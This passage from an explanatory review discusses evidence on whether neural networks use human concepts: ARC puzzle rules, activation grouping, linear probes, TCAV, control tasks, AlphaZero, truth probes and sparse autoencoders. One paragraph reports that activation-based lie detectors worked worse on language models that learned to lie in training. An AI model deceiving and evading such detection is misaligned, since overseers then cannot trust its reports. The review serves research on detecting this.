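| Correct-unintended | 20.9 | 19.7 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
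| Incorrect | 6.3 | 7.9 | 9.1 | 4.1 |
| Missing or unclear | 0.0 | 0.0 | 1.1 | 18.8 |

Without Python, when o3 solved 77.1% of the puzzles, 68.4% of the rules behind its correct grids were correct-intended, 22.4% correct-unintended and 9.2% incorrect.

The last row of the table makes the size of the gap between people and models less certain, because it depends on human rules that the researchers could not classify. Excluding those, 91.1% of the human rules were correct-intended. If all the unclassified rules were in fact unintended or wrong, the human total for such rules would be about 26%, almost the same as o3's 27%. That is an extreme assumption, and the wording of the rules also suggests a real difference, since people more often wrote about shapes, lines and other objects, and the models about cells, rows and numbers.

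Without Python, o3 stated a correct-unintended rule for 48.2% of its wrong grids and a correct-intended rule for only 8.2%. Together with the figures for its correct grids, this implies that o3 got about 97% of the grids right when it stated the intended rule, and about 61% when it stated an unintended rule that fitted the demonstrations. A single test grid therefore exposed roughly four in ten of the unintended rules.

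Whether a rule counts as unintended is sometimes debatable. In an "inside and outside" puzzle, Gemini proposed erasing every magenta cell that touched an empty area connected to the edge of the grid. The researchers classed this as using local connections instead of containment, but on a grid, being connected to the edge is close to what "outside" means. Gemini's rule can still differ from the intended one. For example, if a solid magenta block three cells wide and three high lay outside, Gemini's rule would erase its rim but leave the middle cell.

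For images, by contrast, accuracy understated how often the models found the intended rule. Without Python, o3 solved 5.6% of the puzzles but stated a correct-intended rule for about 30% of them. With Python, the figures were 29.2% and 40.0% for o3, and 5.8% and 23.5% for Gemini. The models often misjudged the size of a grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place, so their answers could be wrong even when they had found the intended rule.

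### Is the stated rule the one the model used?

All of this evidence depends on the models' own descriptions of their rules, which may not reflect how they produced their answers. Beger and colleagues checked whether each stated rule would produce the accompanying grid. For text puzzles with Python, it did for 98.1% of o3's answers, 94.5% of Gemini's and 92.4% of Claude's, so the models probably did not invent the rules independently of their answers.

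The check can't distinguish between two rules that produce the same grid. In one puzzle, the solver had to return the colour in the middle of a row. Claude's stated rule was to find the digits that occurred least often, put them in ascending order and return the second, which gave the right colour. Claude may have followed that rule, or it may have picked the middle cell and misdescribed its choice. A wrong grid that matches the stated rule is better evidence, because the model can't simply have applied the intended rule and misreported it. People's explanations of their own choices can also be unreliable, so the human figures have the same weakness.

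The rules also varied between attempts. When the team ran 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same class all three times in only 54% to 56% of cases, although the overall percentages hardly changed. It is therefore safer to say that o3 tends to use unintended rules on a certain share of puzzles than to say that it lacks a particular concept.

A test can avoid relying on descriptions by breaking the correlation directly. Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits in ordinary ARC puzzles with symbols such as "!" and "&", which have no obvious order, so a rule about the larger number no longer works. The accuracy of a later model, GPT-5.2, fell over two runs from 77.2% and 80.8% to 63.2% and 67.1%. But the symbols were also less familiar than the digits, which could have made the puzzles harder even for a model that was using the intended concepts. Shuffling which digit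 stands for which colour would be a cleaner test, because it would keep the familiar format.

### Newer models and five uses of one rule

The three models in the ConceptARC study have since been replaced. Later studies have tested newer models on similar puzzles, though without classifying their rules as intended or unintended. Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on whether they could use one rule in several ways. After seeing the demonstrations of an ARC puzzle, a model had to do five things besides solving it:

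- write a program that carries out the rule;
- decide which of five new pairs of grids follow the rule;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

Someone who understands a rule should be able to do all of these. The three models named above solved 84% to 89% of 400 public puzzles in the usual way. But the five models each passed all five extra tasks on only 21% to 58% of those puzzles, and on 1% to 8% of 50 new puzzles that the researchers wrote. The models also ranked differently on the extra tasks. Kimi K2.5 solved 24 percentage points fewer of the public puzzles than Claude, but passed all five tasks about as often.

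Even a solver that makes only occasional slips will pass five tasks less often than one, so the lower figure is unsurprising. The consistency of the models' answers is more telling. The researchers took the public puzzles for which a model had written a correct program and compared that program with the model's other answers. Wrong answers agreed with the program only 21.1% of the time, so most of these mistakes did not come from faithfully applying the rule the model had written down.

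Beger, Yi and Mitchell conclude that models may state a rule correctly yet fail to apply it consistently. But each task began in a fresh conversation, so a model had to work out the rule again every time and may have found a different one. This could explain some of the contradictions, given how much the rules varied between attempts in the ConceptARC study. Either way, one correct program is weak evidence that a model has a stable grasp of the rule.

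### A larger set of puzzles

In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) built a program that generates puzzles for the same 16 concepts. The program combines a layout (what is on the grid), a selector (which objects the rule applies to) and an action (what happens to them). For example, a layout might have red dots in and around a yellow rectangle. Selecting the dots inside the rectangle and turning them green makes an "inside and outside" puzzle. Changing only the selector, to the dots above the rectangle, makes an "above and below" puzzle.

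The dataset contains 1,600 puzzles, 100 for each of 16 concepts, with three demonstrations and ten test grids per puzzle. People checked every puzzle and corrected the 6.2% that were inconsistent or ambiguous. An annotator who didn't know the intended concepts then labelled each puzzle with one of the 16 concepts or "other", and chose the intended concept for 96.75% of them. This shows that a person can recognise the concepts in the puzzles, but the puzzles may still be solvable without using them.

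Mondorf and colleagues tested eight models whose weights are public. The best, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63.48% of the test grids right. It did well on "center" (83.27%) and much worse on "same and different" (36.27%) and "count" (33.30%). On the original ConceptARC puzzles, it scored 86.67%, above the human figure of 73.0%. But those puzzles have been public since 2023 and may have been in its training data. The researchers also didn't ask the model to state its rules.

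Testing each puzzle on ten grids makes it easier to detect a rule that fits only the demonstrations. Qwen3.5-27B solved at least one of the ten grids for 93.21% of the puzzles, but all ten for only 23.17%. If it had solved the same share of grids overall (63.48%) but its successes had been spread at random, it would have solved all ten for about 1% of puzzles (0.6348¹⁰ ≈ 0.01). So it seems to have found a reliable rule for a fair number of puzzles, and a partial rule or one that it applied unreliably for many others.

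More demonstrations help exclude unintended rules. The researchers also trained VARC, a small network with 18 million weights, from scratch on the demonstrations. With three demonstrations per puzzle, it got 17.59% of the test grids right and solved all ten grids for 2% of the puzzles. With 24, it got 77.4% of the grids right and solved all ten for 58.3% of the puzzles. This was better than any of the much larger models, though those models were given only three demonstrations per puzzle.

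### How the models group the puzzles

Mondorf and colleagues also tested whether puzzles that share a concept produce similar patterns of activation in the models. They fed a model three demonstrations of a puzzle and recorded the activations in each layer at the closing bracket of the third finished grid, where the model has just read everything it needs to infer the rule. They averaged these activations over eight different sets of demonstrations, then subtracted the average over all the puzzles. The resulting list of numbers for each puzzle reflected how it differed from the rest.

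To measure grouping, they took a puzzle A, a puzzle B with the same label and a puzzle C with a different one, and asked how often A's list was closer to B's than to C's. Closeness here depends on the angle between two lists, treated as arrows in a space with many dimensions. If the label made no difference, B would be closer half the time. In the layer of Qwen3.5-27B where puzzles grouped most strongly by action, the results were:

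| Label | How often B was closer |
| --- | --- |
| Action | 73.4% |
| Concept | 64.5% |
| Layout | 62.5% |
| Selector | 57.7% |

Puzzles about moving objects tended to have similar representations even when they belonged to different concepts. Early layers grouped puzzles mainly by layout, and the action mattered more in later layers. Other models showed a similar pattern.

Puzzles with the same action might look alike, so the researchers compared only puzzles B and C that had the same kind of layout and were similar in size, colours and number of changed cells. The figure for actions fell only from 73.4% to 71.6%. With visual features of the grids instead of the model's activations, the figure was about 60%.

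These results suggest that the model sorts puzzles more by what happens to the objects than by the designers' concepts, but they don't show that the concepts are absent. The figure for concepts is well above 50%, and even if it were much lower, a concept could still be easy to read from the model. Suppose a layer has only two units. The first is 3 when the puzzle is about recolouring and −3 when it is about removing. The second is 1 for "inside and outside" and −1 for "above and below".

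| Puzzle | First unit | Second unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recolour what is inside | 3 | 1 |
| Remove what is inside | −3 | 1 |
| Recolour what is above | 3 | −1 |
| Remove what is above | −3 | −1 |

The first puzzle in this table is much closer to the third, which shares its action, than to the second, which shares its concept. With many puzzles of each type, the measure would give 100% for actions and 75% for concepts. But the second unit alone indicates the concept perfectly, and a later layer could use that unit.

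VARC, which learns a list of numbers for each puzzle, shows some sign of such a structure. In a two-dimensional plot of these lists, puzzles about enlarging objects formed one cluster. Within it, puzzles that enlarge objects inside a container were separate from those that enlarge objects outside one, and "above" puzzles were separate from "below" puzzles.

The labels also make the comparison uneven. Half of the 16 concepts, such as "copy" and "count", are kinds of action, and for these the figures for concept and action are nearly the same. The other half, including "inside and outside", can be paired with almost any action, so two puzzles with the same concept may require a solver to do very different things.

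The researchers took the activations before the models began the long chain of reasoning they write out before answering. A model might work out that a puzzle is about containment only during that reasoning, in which case these activations would not show it. The researchers also did not establish that the models use the grouping by action. They describe its link with behaviour as correlational, and suggest shifting a puzzle's activations towards another cluster to see whether the model then carries out that cluster's action.

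## Evidence from reading concepts out of activations

Two puzzles that share a concept can produce very different activations even when a single unit indicates the concept perfectly. To find such a unit, or a combination of units that works as well, researchers train a probe on examples labeled for whether the concept is present. A successful probe may still be detecting a proxy for the concept, or information that the network never uses.

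### Linear probes

The most common kind of probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the total into a probability:

P(concept) = σ(v₁z₁ + v₂z₂ + … + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

z₁, z₂ and so on are the activations, the v's are the probe's weights and b is the constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, so the probe outputs "yes" when the total is positive.

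To train the probe, researchers run photographs with and without the concept through the network and record the activations, without changing the network's weights. Gradient descent then adjusts the v's and b so that the probe gives higher probabilities to the right answers. Researchers then test the probe on photographs they didn't use in training, because a layer with thousands of units lets a probe fit almost any small set of labels. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 concepts on 100 photographs each, and every probe sorted its training photographs perfectly.

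Suppose a team trains a probe for "ship" on the 1,000 photographs from the ship example, using a layer that contains only the water unit W. Training gives the probe a weight of about 5.89 and a constant of about −2.94. For a photograph with water, the total is 2.95 and the probability of a ship is 95%. Without water, the probability is 5%. These are the true proportions in the photographs, so the probe is well calibrated and 95% accurate, but it still gives a photograph of an empty sea a 95% chance of containing a ship.

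The same thing can happen when the layer also contains the hull unit H. Researchers often penalise large weights to stop a probe from fitting chance patterns in the training set. If H varied only between 0 and 0.01, while W varied between 0 and 1, the probe would need a weight 100 times larger for H to have the same effect as W, and the penalty could lead it to use W instead.

### Concept vectors and the TCAV score

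A probe's weights define the direction in activation space along which its score rises fastest. In *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) used such directions to estimate how much a concept matters to a network's decisions. To get a vector for "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things and random other pictures, then trains a linear classifier to distinguish the network's activations for the two sets. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

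The next step is to calculate how the network's score for a class, such as "zebra", would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

S = ∇h · v

The gradient ∇h lists how strongly the zebra score h depends on each activation, and v is the concept vector. In a layer with two units and v = (0.6, 0.8), a zebra photograph with gradient (0.5, −0.2) gives S = 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, so a move towards "striped" raises the score. Another with gradient (0.1, −0.3) gives S = −0.18, so the same move lowers it. The TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) score is the share of the class's photographs for which S is positive. Since only the sign counts, a concept with a tiny positive effect on every zebra photograph would get a perfect score of 1.

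Even a random set of pictures produces a vector, so Kim and colleagues repeated the training, typically 500 times with different random pictures, and kept a concept only if its scores differed consistently from 0.5. This check removed a "dotted" vector that had scored highly for zebras in one layer.

The surviving scores were mostly unsurprising, such as red for fire engines, but "female" was highly relevant to "apron". In a network that graded diabetic eye disease, a kind of aneurysm typical of a more serious grade scored fairly high for mild cases. The network often graded mild cases too severely, and the doctor who reviewed the results wanted it to give these aneurysms less weight.

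Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on networks whose reliance on the picture they could measure. They wrote captions such as "cab" on photographs of cabs, zebras and cucumbers, and trained four networks with different shares of wrong captions. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions to see how much each had relied on the picture. All four relied on it for cabs, while for cucumbers the networks trained with more wrong captions relied on it more, and the TCAV scores followed the same pattern. Fifty people shown maps of the influential pixels instead identified the more important feature, picture or caption, only 52% of the time, about as often as by guessing.

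In that experiment, the researchers could build separate example sets for the picture and the caption, but the ship team's photographs don't separate ships from water as cleanly. If the network relies entirely on W, its gradient is (0, 1) for every photograph, where the first number is for H and the second for W. If the team's "ship" vector also points along W, S is 1 for every photograph and the TCAV score is 1, so the team would report that the network is highly sensitive to ships. If water were equally common in the examples with and without ships, the vector would be (1, 0), and both S and the TCAV score would be 0.

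Räz points out that no set of examples, however large, fully determines a concept's meaning. Consistent with this, when Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by similarity to a vector for "CEO", pinstripes came first, presumably because the CEOs in the examples wore suits.

### Control tasks

A probe can also succeed by learning the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied probes that predict parts of speech, such as noun or verb, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. Knowing each word's usual part of speech is most of what this task requires, and a flexible probe might memorise that.

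To measure this, Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag from the same set of 45. "Cat" might get the tag for adverbs, and would keep it in every sentence. Since these tags have nothing to do with grammar, a probe can predict them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. They defined selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on this control task:

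| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

The probes are practically equal on real tags. But the one with 1,000 hidden units learned nonsense tags almost as well, so its 97.3% accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). They may be more accurate on the first layer simply because it makes words easier to tell apart.

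The method assumes that success on random tags comes entirely from the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions this assumption. Its probe, which prompts a language model, scored 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, called selectivity, was the smallest of all the probes compared, although the probe had ranked as the most selective in the paper's other tests.

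The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) states that high selectivity indicates that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property". The water probe is a counterexample. It can give only two answers, water or no water, so it can't memorise random labels and will get about 50% of them right. Its selectivity is therefore 95 − 50 = 45 points.

Researchers can design a control task to rule out a particular proxy. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from a model's written reasoning would work when patched into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning worked more often, so a probe might have detected only position. To test this, one of the paper's controls shuffled the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes did better on the real labels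 than on the shuffled labels.

The ship team could likewise shuffle the labels among the 500 photographs with water, and separately among the 500 without, but only if it already suspected that a probe might be detecting water. The rule "water means ship" would still be right 95% of the time, so the water probe's selectivity would fall to zero. A probe that reads H would score 100% on the real labels and at best about 95% on the shuffled ones.

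### Removing the information

Even a perfectly selective probe for hulls wouldn't show that the network uses the hull unit, since its output may depend only on W. To test for use, researchers can remove the information and see whether the output changes. If v is the concept's direction, scaled to length 1, they replace the activations z with

z − (z · v)v

which sets the component along v to zero and leaves the rest alone. For a ship at sea, H and W are both 1, so z = (1, 1). In the network that relies on water, removing the hull direction (1, 0) leaves (0, 1), and the answer is still "ship". Removing the water direction (0, 1) leaves (1, 0), and the answer becomes "not ship". Over the original 1,000 photographs, the first removal leaves accuracy at 95%, while the second reduces it to 50%.

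A real layer may encode the same information in several directions. After removing one, the researchers have to train a new probe on what is left, and repeat both steps until no probe does better than chance. They should use photographs in which water and ships are unrelated, because with the original photographs the procedure would also remove W.

Removing a concept from a model's activations can also cause damage unrelated to the concept, since it may produce activations that no real photograph would. Researchers can compare the effect with that of removing a random direction, or swap in activations from another input instead.

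### How far probe accuracy can mislead

*Probing the Probes* measures how accurate a probe can be without any examples of its concept. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues used ResNet50, an image classifier, and photographs in which people had outlined the objects. For each of the 148 kinds of object, they trained a standard probe on 50 photographs with the object and 50 without.

The researchers then ran each probe on more photographs that lacked its concept. For example, they ran the "horse" probe on photographs without horses until it had wrongly reported a horse in 50 of them, and trained a second probe to tell those 50 from other horse-free photographs. The second probe could detect horses fairly well, even though none of its training photographs contained one. Across all 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for standard probes and 50% for guessing.

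The two probes for a concept also pointed in similar directions, with an average cosine similarity of 0.62, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. For comparison, the standard probes for "sink" and "toilet" had a similarity of 0.44. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues infer that much of a standard probe's accuracy comes from proxies, which they call spurious correlations.

Some of this overlap may be legitimate. If a false alarm for "horse" is a cow, the second probe can learn about four-legged bodies, which are part of what makes something look like a horse. The first probe also selected the second one's training examples, so the two probes were likely to resemble each other. But a gap of only seven points shows that accuracy barely distinguishes a probe trained on a concept from one trained without it.

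The paper compares five ways of finding a concept's direction:

- **Classifier:** train an ordinary linear probe.
- **Pattern:** subtract the average activations without the concept from the average activations with it.
- **Segmentation:** train the direction to predict which parts of the photograph lie inside the object's outline.
- **Mixed:** average the classifier and segmentation directions.
- **Joint:** train one direction on both tasks at once.

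Each method also has a pooled version. ResNet50 applies the same feature detectors at every position in the image. A pooled probe sums each detector's activations over all positions, so it can't give a feature more weight in one corner than in another.

Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues then propose three kinds of measure to supplement accuracy. Hard accuracy is the probe's accuracy when each photograph has a random background in place of its own. The segmentation score is the share of the positive evidence for the concept that comes from inside the object's outline. Augmentation robustness measures how little the probe's score depends on changes that leave the object in place, such as flipping the picture. If a change alters the activations by Δz, robustness is 1 − |v · Δz|/‖Δz‖, averaged over the photographs. Each cell in the table gives the figure for the standard version first, then the pooled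 one. All figures are percentages except those in the last column.

| Method | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score | Robustness to new backgrounds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Classifier | 82.9 / 84.8 | 55.1 / 57.1 | 16.1 / 18.6 | 0.938 / 0.957 |
| Pattern | 80.4 / 82.3 | 53.5 / 53.9 | 14.3 / 15.5 | 0.908 / 0.913 |
| Segmentation | 63.3 / 72.8 | 59.0 / 60.7 | 23.1 / 22.5 | 0.990 / 0.993 |
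| Mixed | 83.1 / 84.8 | 57.1 / 58.6 | 19.3 / 20.5 | 0.957 / 0.968 |
| Joint | 81.5 / 82.1 | 54.4 / 54.7 | 14.7 / 15.2 | 0.961 / 0.956 |

The segmentation method had the lowest ordinary accuracy and the highest hard accuracy, so a team that chose by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the probe that depends least on background. Pooling improved nearly every figure, but no method did well on random backgrounds, where guessing would score 50%.

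Pasting an object onto a random background makes an odd picture, and if ResNet50 doesn't represent the object properly, which is possible, no probe could find it. The segmentation scores are also hard to judge in isolation, because some of the objects cover only 1% of the picture. Robustness figures above 0.9 are less impressive than they seem, because even a randomly chosen direction would score close to 1. In a space with so many dimensions, almost any change is nearly at right angles to such a direction.

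Images generated to match each direction support the same conclusion. The images for the classifier's "boat" direction contained more water than those for the segmentation method's. For "building", the classifier often relied on the upper corners of the photograph, perhaps as a sign of open sky.

The directions still carried some information about the concepts. When Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues calculated TCAV scores for "dog" for all 1,000 ResNet50 classes, every method gave scores of about 0.7 for the dog breeds and mostly about 0.5 for the other classes. In several late layers the dog breeds didn't stand out, even though concepts generally become easier to decode in later layers. They therefore advise against choosing a layer by probe accuracy alone.

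### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Image classifiers learn from labels people wrote, so it isn't surprising if they acquire some human concepts. By contrast, DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing a human game, and became stronger than any person. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, looked for human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network.

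The researchers defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a chess position. A simple example equals 1 if the player has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. A more complex one is mobility, which scores how freely a player's pieces can move. Many of the functions came from Stockfish, a conventional chess program whose makers had written such concepts into its code, and the researchers added 116 of their own. They calculated each concept's value for positions from 100,000 human games and trained linear probes to predict it from each of the network's 20 main layers, at many stages of training.

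A probe might compute a simple concept directly from the positions of the pieces, so McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the network's raw input. Many concepts were easier to predict from the later activations than from the input. The network can't have added information about the position, since everything it computes comes from the input. The researchers compare this to an encrypted image, which contains as much information as the original but is much harder to use. On this view, the layers put the information into a form that a simple probe can read. As a second control, the researchers trained probes to predict random numbers, to check that the probes couldn't fit just any target.

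Many concepts became decodable at about the same point early in training, when AlphaZero's choice of moves was also changing rapidly. A second training run gave very similar results. When the researchers predicted the network's evaluation of a position from the human concepts, the value of the pieces on the board mattered most early in training, while king safety and mobility became important only later.

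McGrath and colleagues state that their probes measure correlation, not causation, and tend to reconstruct concepts incompletely. Stockfish's mobility score is itself a programmer's simplification of what a grandmaster means by mobility. AlphaZero's designers wanted it to win, whether or not it used human concepts. A follow-up, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), searched AlphaZero's activations for concepts that people lack, kept those it could teach to another program, and turned them into puzzles for four leading grandmasters to study. A probe for human concepts can't find concepts that people lack, because it needs someone to supply the labels.

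### Truth in language models

A probe for truth would be especially useful because it might reveal when a language model produces a statement that conflicts with its own information. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes on a model's activations for thousands of true and false statements, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They trained each probe on all but one topic and tested it on the remaining topic, with fairly good results.

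Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b, and added negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The table gives the range of accuracy over three layers, in per cent:

| Test | Scientific facts | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary statements on a topic left out of training | 81.0–82.6 | 72.2–76.6 |
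| Negated statements, after training on ordinary statements about other topics | 37.3–40.8 | 43.1–55.5 |
| Negated statements, after also training on their originals and on negations from the other topic | 52.6–60.1 | 56.7–62.9 |

About half of the negated statements were true, so most of the results in the middle row are worse than guessing. This may be because the probes detected whether the words in a statement belong together, as "Earth", "orbit" and "sun" do with or without "doesn't".

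Burns and colleagues had proposed a method that needs no labels. It gives a probe pairs consisting of a statement and its negation, and trains it to minimise

(1 − p⁺ − p⁻)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities it assigns to the two. The first term is small if they add up to 1, and the second if one of them is close to 0. Assigning 0.6 and 0.4 gives a total of 0.16, while 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.0001. Burns and colleagues often reached over 80% accuracy. But when Levinstein and Herrmann tried it on simple statements, the probes achieved excellent scores on this formula and only 50% to 57% accuracy. In one layer, they gave an average of 0.968 to statements without a negation and 0.035 to those with one. They had learned to detect the word "not".

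Levinstein and Herrmann think better data would not solve the problem. Training a probe with labels requires statements whose truth people can agree on. For such statements, "true" coincides with "true and easy to verify online", "accepted by the scientific community" and many other properties, and nobody can remove all these proxies without using statements that are hard to label. Methods that rely on logical coherence don't isolate truth either, because other properties satisfy the same constraints. For example, the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is not both, equals 1.

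They also argue that a probe's outputs may not be the model's beliefs. Suppose a man's uncle always predicts the stock market wrongly. The man can forecast it well by reversing the predictions, but his uncle doesn't believe those forecasts or act on them. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) overlooks this possibility. It describes a linear classifier that identifies true statements with 94% accuracy from one layer of Llama-3-8B, and concludes that the model itself determines whether they are true.

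Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, later set out conditions that a belief-like representation should meet. The strongest reply so far takes up these conditions. Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models on all four:

- **Accuracy:** large models' activations strongly distinguish true statements from false ones.
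- **Use:** pushing the activations along the probe's direction reliably changes what the model does next.
- **Coherence:** the probabilities fit together moderately well.
- **Uniformity:** after training on varied data, the direction for truth is consistent across subjects.

The results were best for single attention heads, the components that move information between words. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that the models can have beliefs by some standard philosophical accounts of belief.

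This answers the uncle objection fairly well, since the models' behaviour depends on the direction. It is less clear that the direction represents truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found a direction that affected a model's behaviour but didn't reliably track truth on new data. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that coherence was only approximate, with little exact agreement with the laws of probability.

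*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) gives some evidence against one of the proxies on Levinstein and Herrmann's list. It compared falsehoods that people believed in some past era with falsehoods that they didn't, and found that the direction separating the two was almost at right angles to the truth direction. So the truth probe was probably not just detecting what people of that era believed, though the paper warns that the probe may still track likelihood or coherence. *Did you lie?* evaluated lie detectors and found that those that read activations worked better on more capable models when a prompt told the models to lie. They did much worse on models that had learned to lie in training.

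### How concepts become directions

A truth probe that fails on negated statements has found a direction that works in only one context. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, developed a mathematical theory of when a concept has the same direction in different contexts. They use a simple world of squares and circles, each red or blue. Subtracting the average activations for red circles from those for red squares gives the direction of "square" among red things, u(red). Doing the same with blue shapes gives u(blue). The abstraction score α is the cosine similarity of the two:

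α = u(red) · u(blue) / (‖u(red)‖ ‖u(blue)‖)

If u(red) = (1, 0) and u(blue) = (0.6, 0.8), then α = 0.6. The score predicts how well a probe will transfer. Somebody who trains a probe for squares on red shapes and tests it on blue ones can expect an error rate of about

Φ(−α · ‖u(blue)‖ / 2s)

where s is the spread of the blue activations along the probe's direction and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If ‖u(blue)‖ is four times s, the error is about 2% when α = 1, 16% when α = 0.5, and 50% when α = 0.

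What lowers the score is activity that depends on the combination of shape and colour, such as a unit that is active for red squares and blue circles only. Let ν be the strength of this activity divided by the strength of the activity for shape alone. The same ratio can be calculated for the network's inputs (νₓ) and for its training targets (νᵧ). For a network with one middle layer and no nonlinear functions such as ReLU, Yang and colleagues prove that long training leads to

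α = (1 − √(νₓνᵧ)) / (1 + √(νₓνᵧ))

If νₓ is 1 and νᵧ is 0.25, the score ends at 1/3. If the targets label shape and colour separately, νᵧ is 0 and the score reaches 1 regardless of the inputs. When the targets are more abstract than the inputs, extra layers raise the final score. If a network starts with very small weights, its score can stay close to 1 for a long time before declining to its final value.

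Adding ReLU, a nonlinear function, makes the final score depend more on the inputs and less on the targets. Yang and colleagues also prove that, in very wide networks, ReLU and another common nonlinear function never strengthen a concept's alignment across contexts and usually weaken it. They tested this on Gemma 4, an open language model from Google, by switching off the nonlinear function in the block just before the layer they measured. The abstraction score rose for all 18 concepts they used, such as the difference between an English word and its Spanish translation. Probes transferred at least as well as before for 17 of them, but the average gain was only about one percentage point.

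"Abstraction" has a different meaning here than it does for Colburn and Shute. A layer that contains both H and W gets a perfect score for "hull", because the hull direction is (1, 0) with or without water, even though the information about water is neither neglected nor hidden. The score would be the same if the network never used H. The theory also assumes that all four combinations of shape and colour are equally common, so colour can't serve as a proxy for shape the way water does for ships.

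## Evidence from structure found without labels

Probes need labels, but some methods first look for structure in a network's activations and then compare it with human concepts. The most popular such method for language models is the sparse autoencoder, a model that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit in a language model often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more concepts than it has units. Each concept has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly, which causes little interference when only a few concepts apply to any one input.

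Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to recover these directions. Researchers record a network's activations on many inputs and train the autoencoder, itself a small network, to reproduce them. In the notation of Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, slightly simplified, its output for a list of activations x is

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

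The d's are the learned directions, b is a constant, and the f's are the strengths of the directions for this input. The autoencoder calculates the strengths from x with a layer of weights and a function such as ReLU, so none is negative and most are zero. In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, scaled by λ, that discourages using many directions at once. Some newer versions drop the penalty and keep only the k strongest directions for each input.

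Neither term involves human concepts. Suppose a team trains an autoencoder on the ship detector's layer containing the hull unit H and the water unit W, with every direction having length 1. A list with one direction for hulls, (1, 0), and one for water, (0, 1), reproduces all 1,000 photographs exactly. Each of the 475 ships with water in view needs both directions at strength 1, and each of the 50 exceptions needs one, so the total penalty is 1,000λ.

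A third direction halfway between the other two, (0.71, 0.71), can reproduce a ship at sea by itself, at strength 1.41. Adding it keeps the reconstruction perfect and lowers the penalty to 475 × 1.41λ + 50λ, or about 720λ. Training would therefore favour the longer list, in which the "hull" direction is active for only 25 of the 500 ships. The team would have separate directions for ships at sea and ships out of the water, but no single direction for all ships.

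### Naming the directions

An autoencoder may return tens of thousands of unnamed directions. To name one, researchers collect the passages of text on which it is most active and ask a person or a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed GPT-4o-mini up to 15 such passages for each direction and asked for a short description. They then gave a separate copy of the model the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the direction, and asked it which ones did. The score is the share of correct answers. Guessing would score 0.5, and the directions of an ordinary autoencoder averaged 0.90.

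Researchers can also score a direction's description by simulation. A language model uses the description to predict how active the direction will be at each word, and researchers calculate the correlation between the predictions and the true values. Fuzzing takes less compute. Researchers mark some of the words in a passage and ask the model whether the marked words fit the description.

A proxy can do well on such tests. For example, if somebody named a direction "ship" when it was active whenever water was in view, the name would score 0.95 on the original photographs.

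*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports on a direction in Google's Gemma 2 9B model that was described as representing mentions of living rooms. It detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. (AUC is the chance that a random example with the concept scores higher than a random example without it, so 0.5 is guessing.) When the researchers translated the sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the direction was not active on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English text but suggested a broader concept than the direction covered. Other descriptions were wrong. For example, a direction that picked out Italian items with an AUC of 0.989 had the automatic description "names of researchers and scientific authors".

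### Holes in a concept

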